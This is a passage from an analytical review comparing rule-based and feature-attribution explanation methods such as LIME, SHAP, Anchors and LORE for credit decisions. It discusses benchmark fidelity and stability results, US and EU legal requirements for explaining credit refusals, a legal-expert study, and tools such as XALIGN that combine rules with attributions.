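*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* shows how some evaluation measures suit feature weights and others suit rules. It reports faithfulness, a measure of feature weights, for LIME and SHAP but not for Anchors or LORE. Fidelity suits methods that train a surrogate model. SHAP does not train one, so the researchers had to train an additional classifier on sums of SHAP values. LORE's fidelity was at least 0.98 in all five of its tests, while SHAP's ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 across six. The extra classifier may have lowered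 SHAP's scores, but the results do not suggest that people avoid rules because rules describe models less accurately.

The two toolkits date from 2022, when LIME and SHAP were already well established, so they can't have caused the original gap. Lundberg and colleagues designed 21 measures of local explanations for their own comparison in 2019. Researchers probably built evaluation tools for methods that were already popular, and the tools then made it easier to write more papers about those methods. Testing this would require counting new methods before and after the toolkits appeared.

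Attention is also concentrated on a few methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) examined 30 surveys that together cover over 100 algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five surveys. Anchors was among the few that passed the paper's threshold of ten surveys, but LORE is not on its list of ten methods. Rule methods may suffer more from this concentration because researchers have proposed so many of them without settling on a default.

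### What the law requires

US credit law favours a short list of factors. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. The official commentary states that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One accepted method is to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. For a linear score, this is the SHAP calculation from the first loan example.

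A rule may give the same principal reasons or miss one, even if its precision is high. Rule B contains the two features that counted most against the first applicant. But if a lender copied the anchor about income and loan size into the refusal letter, the letter would omit the missed payment, which contributed most to the refusal.

Long before SHAP existed, Regulation B required lenders to list their reasons for denying credit, so it could have encouraged them to use attributions. It can't explain why rules receive less attention than attributions in health care, where it doesn't apply.

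EU law takes a different approach. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles such a person to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

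That suggestion favours counterfactuals, so LORE's counterfactual rule fits it better than a SHAP chart or an anchor does, provided that the change given in the rule actually alters the model's decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. "Main elements" sounds somewhat more like a list of factors, but a short rule could also provide them. The article's original start date was 2 August 2026. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it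 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Both European developments came too late to explain the gap in papers published up to 2024. They could still affect which methods companies choose from now on.

### Legal experts and compliance scores

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of loan refusals under the GDPR. Each expert took the role of a bank's legal consultant and saw a global SHAP chart plus two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart, counterfactual examples from DiCE, or a pair of LORE rules. Nine experts completed the questionnaire, but only four saw LORE. Six took part in interviews.

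LORE divided opinion the most. One expert called it "hardly helpful", while another found it clearer than the other explanations. All four experts criticised its presentation, especially because it didn't show how changes other than the suggested one would affect the decision. None agreed that it would let a customer contest the refusal effectively. A small majority thought the DiCE examples would, and opinion was evenly split on the local SHAP chart.

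State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand, and some wanted plain text instead of plots. The study has only four answers on LORE, so it can't show that lawyers prefer attributions to rules. It does suggest that if-then form alone doesn't make an explanation clear enough for bank customers.

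Sovrano and colleagues took another approach and scored ten methods against the AI Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, then weighted the properties by what they thought each article required. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one. For Article 86, the ratings combine as follows:

| | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Average |
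|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements of legal compliance, and the ranking depends heavily on a few of them. Anchors got the lowest possible rating for stability. With SHAP's rating of 4, its average would be 0.81 and it would rank first. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are also disputable, given the examples in which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature first. If both its faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, SHAP would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held under modest changes to the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings in that check.

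Some evidence supports the low stability rating. *Benchmarking and Survey* measured how much explanations changed between similar inputs, where higher scores mean less stability. For boosted trees on German credit data, LIME scored 26, SHAP 38, Anchors 121 and LORE 726. For logistic regression on income data, Anchors scored 22, slightly better than LIME's 24, while SHAP scored 1.5. A small change in the input can add or remove a whole condition in a rule but change an attribution only slightly, so the scale may be harsher on rules. Even so, a lender has good reason to worry if two nearly identical applicants receive different rules.

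### Using both

A lender can use both rules and attributions. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence about a model and condensing the results into rules or trees for its documentation. RuleSHAP itself combines the two approaches by using SHAP values to guide the choice of rules in RuleFit. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) describes a method that turns attributions into rules for time series models. Such methods still require the computation needed to produce the attributions. The PHAR paper estimates that computation for the general version of SHAP grows with the square of the number of features, so a series of 1,000 points takes about 100 times as much as one of 100.

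*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) shows feature attributions and rules in one chart. Each row is a feature, divided into ranges of values. The colour of a range shows its average attribution from TreeSHAP, LIME or a general version of SHAP. A square on top shows how many of the random forest's rules for the chosen class use that range. Where the colours and squares conflict, the user knows to look more closely. On German credit data, all three attribution methods gave the same direction for the effect of other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite.

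That disagreement may come from how XALIGN counts rules. A path that three applicants follow adds as much to a square as a path that 300 follow, whereas attributions depend on how much the prediction changes. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a large square doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. Weighting each path by its coverage would make the comparison fairer.

Three experts tried the tool on a model of cloud data. All three said it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction. The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods than the other two, found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions.
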